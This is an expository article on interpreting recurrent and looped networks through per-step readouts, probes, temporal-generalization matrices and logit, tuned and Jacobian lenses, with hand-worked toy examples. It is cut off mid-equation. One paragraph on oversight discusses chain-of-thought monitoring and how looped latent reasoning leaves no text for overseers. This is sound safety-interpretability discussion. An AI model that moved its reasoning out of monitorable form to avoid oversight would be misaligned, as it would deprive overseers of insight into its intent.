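# Reading a Recurrent Network's Outputs Step by Step: What They Show About How Its Classification Changes

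## Recurrent networks and the outputs they give at each step

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are set by training, then adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In a feedforward network, the numbers travel one way, from input to output, and the computation ends after a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network has at least one loop, so some of the units' earlier outputs return to them as input. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes recurrent networks as cyclic graphs and feedforward networks as acyclic ones. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts distinguished networks with and without circles in 1943, and stressed that a circle can keep a pattern of activity going for later use. Recurrent networks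 are best known for handling sequences such as speech and text, but the definition also covers a network that processes a single still image repeatedly.

A recurrent network has no built-in final round, so whoever runs it chooses how many rounds to allow and can apply the output layer after each one. If the network classifies inputs, this gives a series of provisional classifications. Whether the series shows how the network reached its final classification depends on the network, the output layer and what the reader wants to conclude.

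### The update rule and its unrolled form

The *state* of a recurrent network, h, is the list of activations (the numbers its units produce) that one round of computation hands to the next. One application of the recurrent update is a *timestep*, or step for short; papers also use tick, loop, iteration and recurrence for the same thing. In general form the update is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

where x is the input and F stands for everything the network does in one step. The weights inside F stay the same throughout. Published versions differ mostly in how x enters. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, add it to the transformed state, h(t+1) = f(h(t)) + x(t). This makes it easy to describe a network that receives its input only once: x(t) is zero after the start, and from then on the state alone carries whatever remains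 of the input. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, instead feed the same image into the lowest layer at every step.

Each step of a recurrent network needs only the previous state and the input, so one can unroll the network by writing out its steps side by side as if they were separate layers. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, draw a small network unrolled for three steps, with every arrow running forward instead of looping back. Any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps has a feedforward equivalent like this, in which many of the connections are exact copies of one another. Liao and Poggio reached the same correspondence starting from a feedforward network. A residual network, a very deep image classifier in which each layer adds a correction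 to the previous layer's output, becomes a shallow recurrent network when all its layers share their weights. Sharing weights greatly reduces storage. Spoerer and colleagues' recurrent network has 28.9 million parameters, but when they unrolled it for eight steps and gave every copy its own weights, it had 212.7 million.

Reading a recurrent network's output at step 3 is like attaching the output layer halfway up a deep network. In an ordinary deep network, the shapes often wouldn't match. In a recurrent network, the state at step 3 has the same units in the same places as the state at step 8, so the output layer always fits, though its output may be meaningless for kinds of states it wasn't trained on.

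### From a state to class probabilities

A *readout* is any map from a state to class scores. The network's own output layer is one, and a classifier that a researcher fits afterwards is another. Most output layers are linear, s = Wh + b. Each row of the matrix W belongs to one class, and the score for that class is high when the state points in the direction of its row. The softmax function then turns the scores of K classes into probabilities:

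p(i) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K)))

In *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*, Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023) write the readout of their image classifier in this form. They note that softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Their networks omit the bias term b, so lengthening the state vector without changing its direction multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves the same class in the lead. The leading class can still become more probable merely because the activations have grown. For example, doubling scores of 1 and 2 to 2 and 4 raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

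Entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ K bits, when all K classes are equally likely. That maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 10 bits for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers commonly treat low entropy as high confidence, but the top class can still be wrong when entropy is low.

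A *trace* is the series of class scores produced by applying one readout at every step for one input. If the readout is the network's own output layer, the top class at a given step is the *stop-now answer*, the class the network would output if it were halted there. The *decision time* is the last step at which the top class changes. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call the same quantity the decision iteration and define it as the first iteration from which the top candidate never changes. Thorat and colleagues use a narrower version, the step from which an image stays correctly classified. Both versions can be determined only after the run, because a class that has led for five steps may lose the lead at the sixth. A longer run can therefore have a later decision time than a shorter run on the same input.

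### What a new step brings with it

The update equation covers three different situations. In the simplest, the input is a fixed image. Thorat and colleagues run their networks for 10 steps on a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The Continuous Thought Machine, the recurrent network introduced in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), separates steps from data further, since its internal ticks form their own timeline and don't correspond to anything in the input. In the ImageNet version, which Hannagan (2026) describes in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, a conventional image network extracts features from the picture once, and those features stay frozen for 50 ticks. At each tick, an attention mechanism feeds a differently weighted mixture of them into the update. The state may therefore absorb information at tick 20 that it had not absorbed by tick 5, but all of that information was available before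 the first tick.

When the input is a sequence, x changes at each step, and the update becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t+1)). *Incremental Sequence Learning* (2016) gives an example in which the network receives handwritten digits as a series of pen movements. For a 0, the class outputs favour 4 while only the downward part of the curve has arrived. They favour 6 after the lowest point and switch to 0 just before the stroke ends. New input causes these changes. The start of the stroke is compatible with a 4, and a person watching the pen might have made the same guess.

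A language model can also be recurrent. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it scores every entry in its vocabulary, so choosing a token is a classification with a very large number of classes. A standard transformer, the usual architecture, does this in one pass through a stack of different layers. A *looped* or *depth-recurrent transformer* applies the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight such models and divided them by how the prompt enters. In a carry loop, the prompt supplies the starting state, and after that h(t+1) = f(h(t)). In a re-read loop, the state starts as random noise and the prompt enters again at every iteration. Both designs have two kinds of step, tokens and iterations. The input text grows with each new token but stays the same across the iterations within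 a token.

A recurrent network receives new evidence at later steps only when its input arrives as a sequence. With a fixed image or prompt, all the evidence is available from the start, though later steps can transform, combine or discard information and use parts of the input that earlier steps neglected. If the probability of a class rises from 0.6 to 0.9 during such a run, the rise shows that further computation has changed the output, but it takes further argument to call this an accumulation of evidence.

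### A network of two numbers

A network small enough to run by hand makes these definitions concrete. Its state is a pair of numbers, which serve directly as the scores of two classes, A and B. The update halves the state and adds a fixed contribution from the input, which favours B:

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + (0.2, 1)

The run starts at (4, 0), which strongly favours A. The first step gives 0.5 × (4, 0) + (0.2, 1) = (2.2, 1), so softmax gives B a probability of exp(1) / (exp(2.2) + exp(1)), or 0.23.

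| Step | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of B | Entropy (bits) | Stop-now answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | A |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.78 | A |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.99 | B |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 | B |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 0.78 | 0.77 | B |
| Limit | 0.4 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | B |

The answer switches to B at step 2 and never switches back, so the decision time is 2. If d is the score of B minus the score of A, then d(t+1) = 0.5 d(t) + 0.8 with d(0) = −4, so d(t) = 1.6 − 5.6 × 0.5ᵗ. The starting bias halves at every step while the input's contribution builds up and overtakes it between steps 1 and 2. The run approaches (0.4, 2), the only *fixed point*, meaning a state that the update maps to itself, and the trace flattens out as the run nears it.

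Entropy is lowest at step 0, where the answer reflects only the starting state. It rises to almost 1 bit when the answer switches to B, then falls as B becomes more probable. The input contributed the same pair of numbers at every step, so all the evidence for B was present at the first step, and most of the later change comes from the initial bias fading. Someone who saw only the rows from step 2 onward might think the network was gathering evidence for B. The arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that B is the right class.

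### What a reader may conclude from a trace

The most modest conclusion is that the network would answer B if it were stopped at step 2. This is easy to check by applying the network's own output layer to the state at that step, then following its usual rule for turning outputs into an answer. The rule can matter a good deal. Spoerer and colleagues average the readouts of all the steps so far, because this gave better accuracy than the latest readout alone. In the example, averaging the probabilities from step 0 on would delay the switch to B from step 2 to step 5. The Continuous Thought Machine, in Hannagan's account, takes its answer from the tick with the lowest entropy. Under that rule, the network in the example would return A however long it ran, because no later step has an entropy as low as the starting state's.

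A recurrent network's output at an early step can be the answer it would actually give if stopped there and still be useless. The recurrent classifiers in *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks* (2020) had states that separated the classes early in the sequence, but their output layer could use that information only after a fixed sequence length. *Per-step training*, which applies the loss to the output at every step, pushes a network toward giving useful answers early. Spoerer and colleagues trained their networks this way, as did Thorat and colleagues.

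Concluding that the state at some step contains a given piece of information, such as the class, requires evidence from many inputs. A single trace is not enough, because a readout that always returned B would look just as good on an input that belongs to B. Researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the information from the states of the already trained network, and test it on inputs they did not use to train the probe. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) determines what value a variable, such as the length of the sentence, should have at each step, trains a classifier to predict that value from the hidden state, and uses the classifier's accuracy to measure how well the network keeps track of the variable. Information that some readout can recover is called *decodable*.

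The class a probe can decode from the network's state can differ sharply from the answer the network would give if stopped at that step. After one step from (4, 0), the two-number state equals (2, 0) plus the input's contribution. A probe that subtracts 2 from A's score would therefore identify the class the run will settle on for every input, at a step where the output layer still returns A in the example. The probe succeeds partly because its builder knew the starting state. Probe results therefore need a comparison, such as the same probe on an untrained network, to separate what the network has computed from what the probe or the raw input supplies.

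The strongest conclusion one could draw from a trace is that the network uses what the trace displays to reach its final answer. Observation alone cannot establish this, however accurate the probe. It requires an *intervention*, which means changing the state during a run to see whether the output changes. In the example, an intervention shows that B's lead at step 2 does not cause B's win at the end. If the state is set back to (4, 0) at step 2, the run still approaches (0.4, 2), and B regains the lead two steps later. The final answer depends on the input's contribution, not on which class was ahead along the way.

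In larger models too, a pattern in the internal states does not necessarily explain the model's behaviour. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied language models that replace written reasoning with internal states. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in those states that resembled a search through several candidate paths. Aswal and colleagues also found it in a comparison model without recurrence, and the patterns they tested did not consistently affect behaviour. They conclude that claims about mechanism require both matched controls and causal tests. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), two such models could almost always produce the same final answers on logical reasoning datasets without the internal reasoning steps.

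### Why people want such traces

A trace helps someone debugging a classifier find where an error arose. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that applies the output layer after every word of a sentence and colours the word by the intermediate prediction. In the paper's example, a comment classifier labels an insulting sentence positive. The prediction is negative at the words "ugly head" and turns positive at "quarters", a word that occurs in 27 positive training sentences and 1 negative one. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used DeepSeer identified the causes of misclassifications more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular tool that scores each word's importance without access to the network's states. DeepSeer also has several other displays, so the study does not show how much the word-by-word predictions helped.

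Engineers can also use a trace to save computation. Spoerer and colleagues ran their image classifier until the entropy of its averaged output fell below a threshold. Easy images took fewer steps than hard ones, and for the same average amount of computation, the network was about as accurate as feedforward networks of a similar size. The method assumes that a low-entropy output is likely to be correct. In the two-number example, a threshold of 0.5 bits would stop the run at step 0 and return A.

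Researchers who study human vision want these step-by-step outputs because people also take longer with some pictures than with others. Spoerer and colleagues treated the step at which entropy crossed the threshold as the model's reaction time, and compared it with the times of 20 people who sorted 96 pictures into animate and inanimate. Their best recurrent network predicted the human times better than every feedforward network they tested, though less well than people predict one another. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) use the area under the whole curve of the model's uncertainty over time instead of one crossing point, so a stimulus that keeps uncertainty high for longer counts as slower. They trained the models without human reaction times, and the measure still followed human patterns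 across four visual tasks.

Oversight is a more recent motive for reading outputs at each step. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that people can monitor this text, though imperfectly, for an intent to misbehave, and that this opportunity may be fragile. Repeated passes through the same layers leave no text to monitor. The concern reached a wider public in September 2026, when Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, discussed a report that OpenAI had given its Astra model a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to follow. When a model computes through repeated passes, a readout at each step can partly replace the missing text, but an overseer will also need interventions to find out what drives an answer.

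## When an output layer can read an earlier state

Training fits an output layer to the states it receives. If the layer is applied only after the last step during training, it isn't fitted to earlier states, where the network may represent the classes differently. Its scores for those states can then misrepresent what they contain.

### What the loss requires of an intermediate state

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Let p_c(t) be the probability of the correct class c at step t, and let T be the last step. For one training example, the final-step loss is

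L_final = −log p_c(T)

and the per-step loss is

L_step = −(1/T) [log p_c(1) + log p_c(2) + … + log p_c(T)]

The final-step loss acts on an earlier state only through the steps that follow it. Its gradient with respect to h(t), which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that state, is

∂L_final/∂h(t) = J(t)ᵀ Wᵀ (p(T) − e_c)

Here W is the output layer's matrix, p(T) is the list of class probabilities at the end, and e_c is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The matrix J(t) = ∂h(T)/∂h(t) describes how a small change in h(t) affects the last state, h(T). The formula has no term for the output layer applied to h(t) itself. The classes can therefore lie anywhere at step t, provided the remaining steps move them to where the output layer separates them.

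The per-step loss adds a direct term, Wᵀ(p(t) − e_c)/T, to the gradient with respect to the state at every step. Reducing the loss moves each state towards the correct class's row of W, so the same output layer has to work at every step. The loss also rewards correct early answers, so it can change what the network computes as well as how well the output layer can read its states. If the input arrives piece by piece, the loss cannot supply evidence the network hasn't yet received, and the lowest average loss at an early step comes from dividing the probability among the classes that still fit.

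A loss computed at the final step constrains the intermediate states least when an unrolled network has separate weights for each layer. Any layer can apply a reversible transformation to the state, and the next layer can undo it without changing the output. A recurrent network is more constrained because it uses the same weights at every step, but the way its state encodes information can still change steadily from one step to the next.

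### A code that rotates

Suppose a network has a state of two numbers, and its output layer uses the first as the score for class A and the second as the score for class B. The final state is (1, 0) for inputs of class A and (0, 1) for inputs of class B. Each step only rotates the state 45 degrees anticlockwise.

| Steps before the end | State, class A input | Probability of A | State, class B input | Probability of B |
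|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 0.27 | (0, −1) | 0.27 |
| 3 | (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.50 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 0.73 | (1, 0) | 0.27 |
| 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.80 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.73 | (0, 1) | 0.73 |

The two classes are equally far apart in the network's states at every step. Even so, the output layer swaps the classes four steps before the end and gets every input wrong. A readout fitted to the states at that step makes no errors, and it only has to reverse the sign of both scores. Two steps before the end, the output layer assigns every input to A. In the trace for a class B input, A leads at first, gains a little, then falls back until B wins. This apparent change in classification comes from applying the output layer to earlier states, which already distinguished the classes.

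With two equally common classes, any readout would get about half the inputs right if the state contained no information about the class. Accuracy far below that, such as 0%, means that the state does contain this information, but in reversed form.

The final-step loss is the same, 0.31 with natural logarithms, for this network and for one that keeps its states at (1, 0) and (0, 1) throughout. Averaged over the five rows of the table, the per-step loss is 0.81 for the rotating network and 0.31 for the still one, so per-step training would favour the still one.

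### Digits read row by row

A trained network can behave much the same way. In *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks*, Horoi, Lajoie and Wolf fed images of handwritten digits, one row at a time, to a recurrent network of 200 units, so each image took 28 steps. After the last row, the network classified just over 93% of the test images correctly.

The researchers then showed the network only the top rows of each image. In one test they stopped the run there and applied the output layer. In another they completed the 28 steps with blank rows. Accuracy was far higher with the blank rows, however many real rows the network had seen. The blank rows gave the network more updates, which brought its state closer to the form that the output layer could read. They added no strokes and were if anything misleading, since they made the digit look cut off.

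Horoi and colleagues plotted the early states with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. By step 4, one cluster consisted of 6s, another mixed 6s with 2s, and a third held the remaining digits. The cluster of 6s persisted through later steps. At step 4 the network has received only a seventh of the picture, so the clusters can reflect only features of the top rows, such as how high a digit's first stroke begins. The plot does not measure accuracy, and the researchers fitted no readout to these states, so the experiment does not establish how many digits a suitable readout would have identified.

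Their last test gives firmer evidence. They showed the network the whole image and then kept it running on up to 500 blank rows. Accuracy fell sharply as soon as the blank rows began, and over the long run it rose and fell in a recurring pattern. The rotating code's accuracy would do the same if the code ran past its end, dropping to 0% after four steps and returning to 100% after eight. Because blank rows are identical for every image, they carry no information about which digit came before them, and a fixed update cannot create that information. So whenever accuracy recovers, the state must have held information about the digit during the preceding trough, in a form that the output layer misread.

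### Intermediate boards in the Game of Life

With digits, nobody knows what a state halfway through should contain, but in the Game of Life the correct intermediate boards are known. The game is a grid of live and dead cells in which a fixed rule about neighbouring cells determines each board from the one before. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a later board from the first. An encoder turns the first board into a state, a recurrent block updates the state several times, and a decoder turns the last state into a board. After training, they applied the decoder to the intermediate states and compared the resulting pictures with the true intermediate boards.

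Their match score for n decoded states and a game of m boards is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(hᵢ, sⱼ) / min(n, m − 2)

where i runs over the decoded states and j over the boards between the first and the last. The function f is 0 if fewer than 95% of the cells agree. Otherwise it is 1, or 0.5 if another decoded state has already matched the same board. With equal numbers of steps in the network and the game, a score of 1 means that every intermediate board appears. The score gives credit for matches in any order and can exceed 1 when the network has more steps than the game. The 95% threshold is demanding only on busy boards, since an empty grid would match any board with fewer than 5% of its cells alive.

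For three steps, the average score was 0.99 when training included an autoencoder loss, which makes the encoder and decoder reproduce the first board with no recurrent steps between them. The score was 0.56 without that loss, and 0.40 with the loss but separate weights for each step. The researchers counted only networks that reached 99% training accuracy on the final board, so the low scores do not come from networks that failed at the task. The results fit the argument about losses. The autoencoder loss ties the first state to the decoder's code, and the final-step loss ties the last state to it. Shared weights make it harder to switch to a different code in between, while separate weights let each step recode freely.

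Wichers and colleagues also followed 15 three-step networks through training, with only the fourth board as a training target. On average, the decoded second board reached 98% agreement with the true one 5,533 training steps before the fourth board did, and the third reached it 2,773 training steps before the fourth. This order supports the researchers' view that the networks compute each board from the one before.

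The method failed on a larger network trained on chess. That network may not represent future positions, or it may represent them in more abstract terms than the placement of every piece. The failure is consistent with either explanation.

Some of the scores depend on another addition, adversarial training of the decoder. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real boards from decoded ones, and the decoder learns to fool it. The encoder and the recurrent block stay fixed meanwhile. The scores quoted above use whichever decoder did better. For a subset of the experiments, the paper gives both:

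| Game steps | Network steps | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Ordinary decoder | Adversarial decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | yes | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | no | yes | 0.44 | 0.43 |

A decoder trained to produce plausible boards might add details that the state doesn't hold. In the Game of Life, most of the gain probably does come from what the state holds, because the decoder was never given the intermediate board that belonged to each input, and an invented board would rarely match the right one in 95% of its cells. But the decoder could still do some of the network's computation. A cell's next value depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so a convolutional decoder can compute it, and might output the next board when the state holds the current one. Running the same decoder on states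 from an untrained recurrent block would help to measure how much the decoder computes itself.

Chess has no list of correct intermediate boards to check a decoder's output against, so the only visible sign that an ordinary decoder cannot read a state is that it produces nonsense. Adversarial training suppresses the nonsense, which hides the failure.

### A separate probe for each step

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate linear probe to the states at each step, s(t) = W(t) h(t) + b(t). On the rotating code, these probes are 100% accurate at every step.

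Unlike the network's own output layer, the probes are fitted with the correct labels to find whatever best predicts the class at each step, and the researcher picks the probe that matches the step. In the rotating code, the state (0, −1) stands for A two steps before the end and for B four steps before it, so a readout that uses only the state cannot be right both times. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a linear probe measures the quality of a representation independently of whether the network's classifier uses it correctly. Probe accuracies therefore show what class information is available at each step, which may be far more than the stop-now answers reflect.

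Probes can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain that this happens because, with enough random nonlinear features of an input, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function of it. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from about 100 random features. They also probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probe explained 88% of the variance in these positions when applied to the trained model and 33% when applied to the same architecture with random weights.

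The figure for random weights doubled to 66% when Kutluozen and colleagues chose the probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance. A fixed penalty makes it harder for the probe to use features that vary little. Activations in recurrent networks often grow from step to step, so a probe with the same penalty throughout could appear to find more information at later steps when only the scale has changed. Choosing the penalty separately for each step, or rescaling the states to equal variance, guards against this.

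*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports two baselines for probes that tell pairs of concepts apart in a language model. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50. With correct labels on an untrained network, median accuracy was 0.65 or 0.80, depending on where in the layer the probe read. A probe can therefore score well above chance on a network that has not been trained. After training, median accuracy was between 0.998 and 0.999 at every reported checkpoint, too close to 1 to rank checkpoints or layers. The probe's margin, which measures how widely it separates the two groups, still changed, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8. Similarly, a recurrent network could keep changing while its probe accuracy stays near 100%.

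A control task tests how much a probe can memorise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe giving the inputs random labels and training the same kind of probe on them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so a probe with 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. In work on language, each word usually keeps the same random label, so a probe that memorises words can score well even on new sentences. Results can also shift with details of the fitting. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal class sizes and the split between training and test data. With one probe per step, each of these can cause a bump in the curve, so it is worth repeating the fit with several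 seeds and splits.

A linear probe can also miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. Conversely, a probe that is powerful enough can compute the answer itself. Applied to the raw image, such a probe is just another image classifier. Barez and colleagues advise using the least expressive probe that works, and present a method based on description length, in which a property counts as more strongly encoded when a simpler probe can extract it.

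Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests that measure more than the probe's accuracy. The first predicts the state from the variables and measures how much of the state's variance they explain. On their drawn scenes, this was 18% in the trained DINOv3 and 2% with random weights, a much larger ratio than with ordinary probes. The second considers only the directions in which the states vary most. Across the 32 leading directions, the variables explained on average 17% of the variance in the trained model and 2% with random weights. The third trains a probe on scenes in one drawing style and tests it on another. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 with random weights. Together, these tests make it less likely that the probe has picked out an incidental combination of features, but none of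 them shows that the model uses the positions.

### One classifier for every step

A diagnostic classifier meets a stricter requirement, because a single readout has to work at all steps. It also predicts a quantity that changes during the run, so the researcher must state in advance what the network should be tracking. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema applied the method to a 15-unit recurrent network that reads bracketed sums word by word and outputs the result.

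They compared two ways of doing such a sum. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the earlier results until the bracket closes. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), just after the 3, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the current bracket, and the cumulative strategy holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. For each strategy, the researchers trained a linear model to predict its values from the network's states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted and actual values correlated at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.

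Comparing the strategies provides a control, since the same kind of probe is applied to the same states for both. It cannot rule out a third strategy that resembles the cumulative one, and two results suggest that the network used something like this. The predicted values changed smoothly where the true running total jumps, and accuracy was low for expressions whose brackets open one after another towards the right, which should be no harder under the cumulative strategy. Because the probe is trained on values the researcher computed, it can also succeed by using another quantity that happens to vary with them. Hupkes and colleagues kept the probe linear for this reason, and warned that a more complex one might infer features that the network never uses.

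A diagnostic classifier for the class would fail on the rotating code, even though the class can be decoded at every step. Failure can therefore mean either that the information is missing or only that its encoding changes from step to step.

### Training at one step and testing at another

*Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a method that separates these cases in recordings of brain activity. The researcher trains a classifier at each moment and tests it at every moment without refitting. The results fill a square matrix, with training time down the side and test time along the top. The diagonal holds the ordinary results, where the classifier is trained and tested at the same moment.

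If the code stays the same, every classifier works at every time and accuracy is high across the whole matrix. If the code keeps changing, accuracy is high only near the diagonal. Accuracy below chance away from the diagonal indicates a reversed code. In King and Dehaene's simulations, a sustained signal, a chain of different signals and a signal that lapses and returns all gave the same accuracy along the diagonal and differed only in the rest of the matrix. They found both the diagonal and the square pattern in real responses to sound. Classifiers could detect an unexpected sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after its onset, but each one worked only briefly, which gave the diagonal pattern. The later response to a rare melody gave the square pattern.

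For the rotating code, each entry depends only on the number of steps between training and testing. If ties count as half right, accuracy is 100% when the readout is tested at the step it was trained on, and 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at one, two, three and four steps away. The trace from the network's own output layer corresponds to the row of this matrix trained at the last step. The full matrix shows whether a low value in that row is due to missing class information or an unsuitable readout.

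Off-diagonal entries are harder to inflate than ordinary probe results, because the classifier was not trained on the step on which it is tested. It is still trained on labels, so the baselines for probes apply here too. King and Dehaene also require new test inputs, even when the test time differs from the training time. In a recurrent network, the states for one image at steps 5 and 6 may be almost identical, so a classifier could otherwise score well by having memorised the image. They also prefer the area under the curve to plain accuracy. The area under the curve is how often the classifier gives a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other. If all the states have shifted by the same amount, a classifier may put everything in one class and have an accuracy of 50%, while the area under the curve remains perfect.

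The matrix does not show why a classifier stops working. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial, attributes failed transfer to a change in the space that makes the old boundary between classes unsuitable. The same information may have taken a new form, as in the rotating code, or the network may have separated the classes by colour at one step and by shape at another. Classifiers also transfer better from strong signals to weak ones than the reverse, so a network whose activations grow may produce a lopsided matrix even if its code stays the same.

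A moving code may be useful when the input is a sequence. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) uses the method on brain responses to speech and describes how a changing pattern could keep successive words or syllables from interfering with one another. A similar problem arises in a recurrent network that reads one row of pixels at a time, because every row enters through the same input weights. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) applies the method to an artificial recurrent network. It trains decoders to read a location from the network's state at one moment, then measures how the error changes when they are tested at moments further away.

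### Translating a state for the output layer

Instead of replacing the output layer, one can convert earlier states into the form it expects. The main methods come from work on transformers, where the aim is to read a prediction from each layer. In a transformer, each layer adds a correction to the state, h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l)). The *logit lens* applies the final output layer to an intermediate state as it stands:

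LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l)) W_U

Here LayerNorm rescales the state, and the matrix W_U then turns it into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Applying both to an earlier state amounts to setting all later corrections to zero. Applying a recurrent network's output layer at every step is the same procedure with steps in place of layers, and researchers have also used it on looped transformers such as Huginn and Ouro.

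In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens can be unreliable. In two of the language models they examined, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the word just read rather than a plausible next one. The lens was also biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probability distribution over the vocabulary differed from that of the final output by 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small model and one 75 times larger. They concluded that the lens's predictions across layers cannot be read as a belief changing in response to evidence, because rational beliefs do not drift in a predictable direction.

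Their *tuned lens* fits an affine translator, a matrix A and an offset b, for each layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A_l h(l) + b_l)

The offset represents the average of the missing corrections, and the matrix accounts for changes between layers in how the states encode information. Training adjusts both so that the output comes as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. It doesn't use the correct answers, so it doesn't reward the translator for learning anything that the model did not. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, but its performance fell as the statistics of the layers' states diverged. They also found that erasing the directions most important to the lens had a correspondingly large effect on the model's output.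 *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) extends both lenses to recurrent language models, again reading from layer to layer.

A tuned lens is trained to predict the network's final answer, so it shows that answer as soon as an affine map can predict it from the state, whether or not the network has computed it yet. The two-number network is an extreme case. Its state after one step is (2.2, 1), which the translator 2h − (4, 0) maps to exactly (0.4, 2), the final state. The same translator also gives the exact final state for any other input. A tuned lens would therefore show B from the first step on, and the switch at step 2 would disappear. One suitable control is to fit the same kind of translator to the raw input or to the states of an untrained network. If it predicts the final answer equally well from those, the lens is not measuring the network's progress.

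The Jacobian lens, a method from 2026, avoids fitting to the final answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in a layer's state would affect the last layer's state, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J_l for each layer, and the lens is

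lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h(l)))

This is an average of the matrix J(t) from the gradient of the final-step loss. On the rotating code, it would recover the missing rotation exactly, without labels or fitting. In a real network the later layers are not linear, so the average can be far from the effect on a particular input. Gurnee and colleagues found the readings noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The basic method also covers only concepts that a single token can express.

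The Jacobian lens also omits whatever the input adds after the state being read, which matters for networks that receive the same image or prompt again at every step. In the two-number network, each step halves the state's influence and adds a new contribution from the input. After one step, the Jacobian lens would favour A, as the output layer does, because the state's own contribution still favours A. The tuned lens would show B, because the state already contains enough information about the input to predict that the network will settle on B.

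## How the predicted class changes when a network looks at one image repeatedly

Per-step training fits the output layer to the network's states at every step. If a network trained this way processes one image repeatedly and its predicted class changes between steps, a poorly fitted output layer is probably not the cause. The change may come from further processing of the image, or only from a starting state that happened to be close to the border between two classes.

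### Broad classes before narrow ones

Zamir, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Feedback Networks*, trained a recurrent network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups of five. The network is a stack of modules called convolutional LSTMs. Each module receives the output of the module below it and its own previous state, and the lowest one receives the same image at every step. A module keeps a memory c, which it updates by

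c(t) = f(t) ∘ c(t−1) + i(t) ∘ c̃(t)

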